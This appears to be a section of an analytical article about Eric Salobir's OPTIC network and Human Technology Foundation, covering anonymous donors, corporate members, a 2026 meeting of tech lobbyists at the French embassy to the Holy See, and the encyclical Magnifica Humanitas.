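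On 19 June 2026 the foundation launched a coalition of more than 25 companies on agentic AI, systems that can carry out whole processes with little human direction. The consulting firm Artefact (2026), a member, published the plan. Starting that summer, the coalition would study the effects on tasks and jobs, then identify the roles most at risk in the autumn. It would then design a platform to help employees move between companies, and training for those who have to change occupation. The foundation expected recent graduates to have particular trouble finding work in marketing, communications, auditing and law.

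"It is a fact that certain professions are becoming less viable," Salobir said in the announcement. The coalition therefore assumes that companies will automate, and tries to help the people affected. This could greatly help employees whose jobs are going anyway. This approach leaves out whether replacing a person with software changes the work itself, a question Salobir had raised about judges in 2018.

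## Money, corporate members and the 2026 meeting in Rome

In its coalition on agentic AI, the Human Technology Foundation studies job losses together with companies that may cause them. OPTIC also worked closely with the industry and had technology executives on its board. Organisations like these can learn things that companies would not tell outsiders, but they may hesitate to criticise the people who fund them or give them access. That risk depends partly on who funds them and on what terms, and little about either is public.

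### OPTIC's unnamed donors

In 2018 Salobir told Cassini that OPTIC kept its donors' names private because it did not want its research to seem dependent on private interests. He said people were helping in a personal capacity.

The first part of this explanation concerns how research looks to readers, who would trust a study of AI less, sometimes unfairly, if they learned that a technology company had paid for it. But anonymity protects research from its funders only if the researchers don't know who the funders are either. Salobir presumably knew who the donors were, since Nicolas Tenaillon, a friend from his theology studies, told Cassini that Salobir was very good at raising money. He could therefore be as reluctant to offend them as if he had published their names.

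Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the claim that people gave in a personal capacity. Even if the claim is true, a personal gift can come from someone with a business interest in the results. Carlo d'Asaro Biondo, for instance, was both an OPTIC board member and Google's link to the Vatican. Cassini does not report that he gave money, but if he had, it would have been hard to tell whether he was acting as a private Catholic or as a Google executive.

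Salobir could have offered a better defence. Some of his contacts did not want to link their companies with a Catholic priest, and donors may have asked for anonymity for the same reason. That would justify leaving out their names, but OPTIC could still have published its total income, the size of its largest gift and the share of income from people in the technology industry.

At least one supporter, the Zermatt Summit Foundation, identified itself. Its *Partnership with the OPTIC network* announces a "contribution" to OPTIC's work, but does not give a sum or specify that it was money. The foundation wants a more humane globalisation and shares OPTIC's belief that technology should serve the common good, so its support raises no obvious conflict of interest. The contribution shows that institutions as well as individuals helped OPTIC.

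### The foundation's corporate members

By May 2026, Politico's *Silicon Valley Takes Its AI Pitch to Pope Leo* had listed three of the Human Technology Foundation's members: Google, the chip designer Qualcomm, and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies, police forces and businesses. All three have a direct interest in how governments regulate AI.

It is less clear what membership means. The foundation's network has several thousand members, so a member could be a major sponsor or just someone on a mailing list. Neither Politico nor the foundation's profile at the Council for Inclusive Capitalism mentions fees, voting rights or a say in choosing research topics.

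The companies' influence depends on the foundation's budget as well as on their fees. Suppose the foundation raised and spent €1 million a year and each of the three companies paid €20,000. If all three left in protest at a report, the foundation would lose 6 per cent of its income and could carry on. If each paid €200,000, it would lose 60 per cent and might have to close. Its staff would know this before they wrote the report, so the companies could influence it without threatening to leave.

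The foundation also advises governments and large companies, whose interests can conflict. A government seeking advice on regulating AI would want to know whether its adviser also works for the companies the rules would apply to. Many consultancies work for both sides too, and they can reduce the problem by disclosing their clients and using separate teams.

Lobbying registers could fill some of these gaps. The HATVP, the French state authority for transparency in public life, runs France's register to inform citizens about contacts between lobbyists and public officials when officials are taking or considering a decision, according to its *Représentants d'intérêts* (2025). In the European Union's register, non-commercial organisations report their whole operating budget, while those that represent commercial interests report what they spend on lobbying, according to Integrity Watch EU's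 *Lobbyists*. If the foundation registered there as a non-commercial body, its entry would show its total budget but not how much it spent on lobbying.

Politico does not mention an entry for the foundation in either register. A missing entry would not in itself show that the foundation had broken any rule, because an organisation's duty to register depends on its activities, not its membership. The registers are also not intended to record approaches to the Holy See, which is neither a French nor an EU authority.

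### 29 April 2026

In 2024 Salobir helped the French embassy to the Holy See launch the French AI Observatory in Rome, which Politico describes as a forum for closed-door exchanges between the technology sector and Vatican officials. These exchanges began under Pope Francis and have become more frequent under Leo XIV, who succeeded him in May 2025.

On 29 April 2026, Salobir led a small group, including representatives of Meta, Google and Amazon, across St Peter's Square for a brief encounter with Pope Leo. They then spent hours at the embassy with Paolo Ruffini, who heads the Dicastery for Communication, the successor to the secretariat that Salobir began advising in 2017.

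The companies sent people whose job is to deal with governments. Benoit Tabaka directs public policy and institutional relations for Google in southern Europe, Claire Scharwatt heads public policy at Amazon France, and Claudia Trivilino manages public policy for Meta in Italy and Greece. Sarah El Haïry, the French government's high commissioner for children, also attended, along with Adrien Abecassis of the Paris Peace Forum, a former adviser to President Emmanuel Macron.

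The meeting was about protecting children in the age of AI, but the conversation soon widened to how AI affects human relationships. One participant, who spoke to Politico anonymously, recalled long discussions about the foundations of human development. The group also considered the risks of a tool that is always available to talk to. A child who can turn to a chatbot at any hour may have less reason to put up with friends, who get tired or disagree, and that would be a harm even if the chatbot never said anything dangerous.

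Afterwards the participants drafted a summary to inform France's discussions of digital policy at the G7. They sent it to Clara Chappaz, whom Politico describes as France's minister delegate for AI and digital affairs. Politico does not report what the summary recommended or which participants wrote it.

### Lobbying or conversation

Politico, which interviewed seven people, describes the April meeting as part of "a quiet lobbying push" before Leo's first encyclical. Companies had good reason to care about that document. In 1891 Leo XIII's encyclical *Rerum Novarum* defended workers' rights during the Industrial Revolution, and, as El Haïry pointed out, several countries drew on it. In the United States, according to The Atlantic, a priest named John Ryan turned the pope's teaching into one of the country's first minimum-wage laws. Leo XIV chose his name partly because he saw AI as another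 industrial revolution.

The meeting could also help a company's reputation, even if the encounter with the pope was short. The Atlantic calls photographs with his predecessor, Francis, a rite of passage for technology chief executives.

A parallel series of events had a similar purpose. In early May the American embassy to the Holy See held discussions on AI and work. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now works for OpenAI, spoke there with Bishop Paul Tighe about the future of workers. Noam Yuchtman, an economist who took part, told Politico that the outreach was partly meant to show the Vatican that some people and companies approach AI ethically.

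The anonymous participant gave a more favourable account of the April meeting. The tone was "more humanist than theological", and some of the executives seemed personally invested in the discussion, while others stayed closer to their talking points. The participant concluded that part of the Vatican wants to put technology at the service of humanity rather than reject it. This account is hard to weigh because the participant could have come from a company, the French government or another organisation.

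The two accounts are compatible. The HATVP, which regulates lobbyists in France, calls lobbying a legitimate way for people to present their views on a public decision or contribute expertise to it. Politico's label is reasonable by that standard, because even a sincere discussion about childhood can be lobbying if one side has sent its public policy staff and the other is preparing an important document.

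Startmag's *How the Vatican engaged in dialogue with the American Big Tech companies*, an Italian account based on Politico's article, describes the same meetings as a "pragmatic, discreet but constant dialogue" and says the Vatican received technical expertise without losing its freedom of moral judgement. It gives no further evidence for this conclusion, so it is another interpretation of Politico's reporting and does not corroborate the participant's account.

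The guest list is more informative than either label. In November 2025, executives from Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI attended a Vatican conference on the dignity of children in the age of AI. Transformer's *Can the Pope spur meaningful action on AI?* reports that AI safety activists also attended, as did Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son took his own life after interacting with a chatbot. Politico names no campaigner or bereaved parent among the guests at the embassy in April, though its list may be incomplete, and El Haïry was there to speak for children. Still, a company's policy director would probably find it easier to talk about human development in general without a bereaved parent in the room.

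The note to Chappaz suggests that the intended audience included the French government as well as the Vatican. The companies' representatives had spent hours with a French official before the group sent the government its conclusions. A paper from talks with a senior Vatican official may also carry more moral authority than one from Google or Amazon alone. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether the companies used that advantage. The note could equally have contained El Haïry's proposals for stricter rules.

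### The encyclical and the companies' interests

Leo signed the encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The Vatican published it on 25 May. Italian newspapers had reported in January that it would appear within months, and the embassy meeting in April took place sixteen days before the signing, probably too late to change much. Earlier meetings had a better chance of influencing the text, and Politico reports that businesses were among those who contributed to its preparation.

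Politico does not describe any specific request from the companies about the text. The industry's recent lobbying in Brussels gives a better idea of what it wanted from governments. By the time the encyclical appeared, EU institutions had agreed to delay some of the strictest parts of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and to exempt industrial uses. The Parliament Magazine's *Pope Leo preaches to the Brussels choir* reports that this followed a major lobbying effort by industry.

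Leo instead called for AI to be "disarmed and regulated in the service of humanity", as *Pope and Anthropic agree AI companies cannot govern alone* (Wagman, 2026) summarises his encyclical. He uses "disarm" to mean freeing AI from domination, exclusion and the concentration of power as well as from military uses. Fortune (2026) reports that he repeatedly criticised AI companies in the text, even though Anthropic's Chris Olah spoke at its launch.

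The clearest objection came from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank. In *Vatican's AI Monopolies Talk Risks Encouraging Bad Tech Policy* (2026), ITIF interprets Leo as holding that neither private arrangements nor light national regulation will be enough. It argues against him using subsidiarity, the principle of Catholic teaching that "higher-level authorities", in the encyclical's words, should not do what "individuals, families, intermediary organizations and local communities" can do for themselves. ITIF asks why markets under the law, or well-designed national rules, could not protect the common good.

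Subsidiarity protects the lower level only where that level can do the job, so it does not settle this. A town can run its own library but has no control over a model that a company trains in one country and sells in a hundred others. National governments fall somewhere in between. ITIF and Leo could therefore both accept the principle, and they disagree mainly on the factual question of how much a single country can achieve.

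Political scientists speak of "capture" when a body that should act for the public instead serves the industry it oversees. *Magnifica Humanitas* is good evidence against capture in this strong sense, because a pope under the industry's control would hardly have written it. The reaction to it is also good evidence. The Economist's *Silicon Valley needs to get God* (2026) notes that some people in the technology industry rejected the document's "protective, regulatory impulses".

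But the companies did not all want the same thing. At the launch, Olah said that AI companies work under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". Wagman also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI leaders, himself included, should not be the ones deciding the technology's future. A papal call for regulation is therefore much weaker evidence of independence from Anthropic than of independence from a company that opposes regulation.

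A critical encyclical also does not prove that the meetings had no effect, because readers see only the final text. An early draft might, for example, have asked governments to license every powerful model, and the drafters might have asked for outside inspections instead after talking with executives. The published text would still criticise the industry, but the companies would have avoided the demand they feared most. Alternatively, the drafters might have learned from the executives how the technology works and written sharper criticism. Only the drafts and the businesses' submissions could show which of these happened.

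The encyclical is Leo's work, not the Human Technology Foundation's. A better test of the foundation would be whether it publishes a report criticising a product made by Google, Palantir or Qualcomm.

### The case for staying close

Cassini asked in 2018 whether Salobir had become too close to his billionaire friends. She quoted Frédéric Louzeau, a priest and research director at the Collège des Bernardins in Paris, who had worked with OPTIC. He found Salobir's optimism "interesting" but thought it should be questioned. The criticism was mild, but it came from someone with no evident hostility to the project. The college had hosted a talk that January at which Salobir appeared with Reid Hoffman and Google's finance chief, Ruth Porat.

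Salobir's optimism rests on his view of why companies cause harm. He told Cassini that he refused to demonise anyone, because people do not do wrong on purpose but from "an incomplete vision of technology". If he is right, conversation is the natural remedy, since it can show people what they are missing. Olah's remark at the launch points to a different cause. An executive may understand that a product harms children and still fear that removing it would send customers to a competitor. A conversation can then change the executive's mind without changing what the company does. A law that binds every competitor removes the fear. Both causes are probably at work, but Salobir's method mainly addresses the lack of understanding.

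Michael Hanby, a professor at the Catholic University of America, told The Atlantic that AI is more than a tool, because it shapes its users in ways they do not always choose. He worries less about an AI apocalypse than about people becoming less human as they hand over reflection and friendship to chatbots. Much of the Church's work with the industry concentrates on the intentions of those who make and use AI, which would make sense if AI were only a tool. But if Hanby is right, even a well-meaning company might build a kind, accurate and safe chatbot whose users lose the habit of thinking for themselves.

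Hanby's argument suggests that priests should sometimes ask whether a technology company's product ought to exist at all, though it does not show that they should avoid such companies. A company's policy director has little authority to answer that question, and a foundation that has the company as a member may be reluctant to ask it. The participants in April evidently discussed a worry similar to Hanby's.

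Cardinal Blase Cupich, the archbishop of Chicago and an adviser to Leo, told The Atlantic that he saw a "possibility" that the collaboration could "go off the rails and even be manipulated" by companies in pursuit of profit. He still thought that the Church should "stay in the game" and try to persuade people. This position is stronger than denying the risk, but in The Atlantic's account he does not say how the Church would recognise manipulation or when it should withdraw.

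Manipulation need not involve money or deceit. The Atlantic suggests that the Church could damage its relationship with the industry if it became too critical. Officials who value that relationship may therefore soften what they say without being asked. So far the encyclical does not seem to have damaged the relationship. In June 2026 Brendan McGuire, the Silicon Valley priest who advises the Vatican on technology, said that it had opened the way to deeper conversations (Gervasini, 2026, *Magnifica Humanitas seen deepening Church-tech ties, former Silicon Valley exec says*). McGuire has worked with Anthropic and favours such contacts, so his optimism is unsurprising, but he is also in a good position to notice if companies break off contact.

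Salobir's defence is that opposition is useless. He compared trying to stop AI to trying to stop the rain: "You can disagree with the rain, but you will still be wet." The comparison fails because AI, unlike rain, is made by people. They decide to train a model, pay for the computers and put the product on sale, and other people can forbid them to. The industry's efforts to delay the AI Act make sense only because laws can change what companies do. Salobir has also argued for years that makers build their intentions into their devices, which cannot be true of the weather.

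Salobir may have meant only that a priest who refuses to meet Google will not stop it from developing AI, just as objecting to rain will not keep anyone dry. That is true, and it is a fair reply to Catholics who want no contact with the industry. It gives him a reason to talk to the companies, but it does not explain why his foundation should also have them as members.
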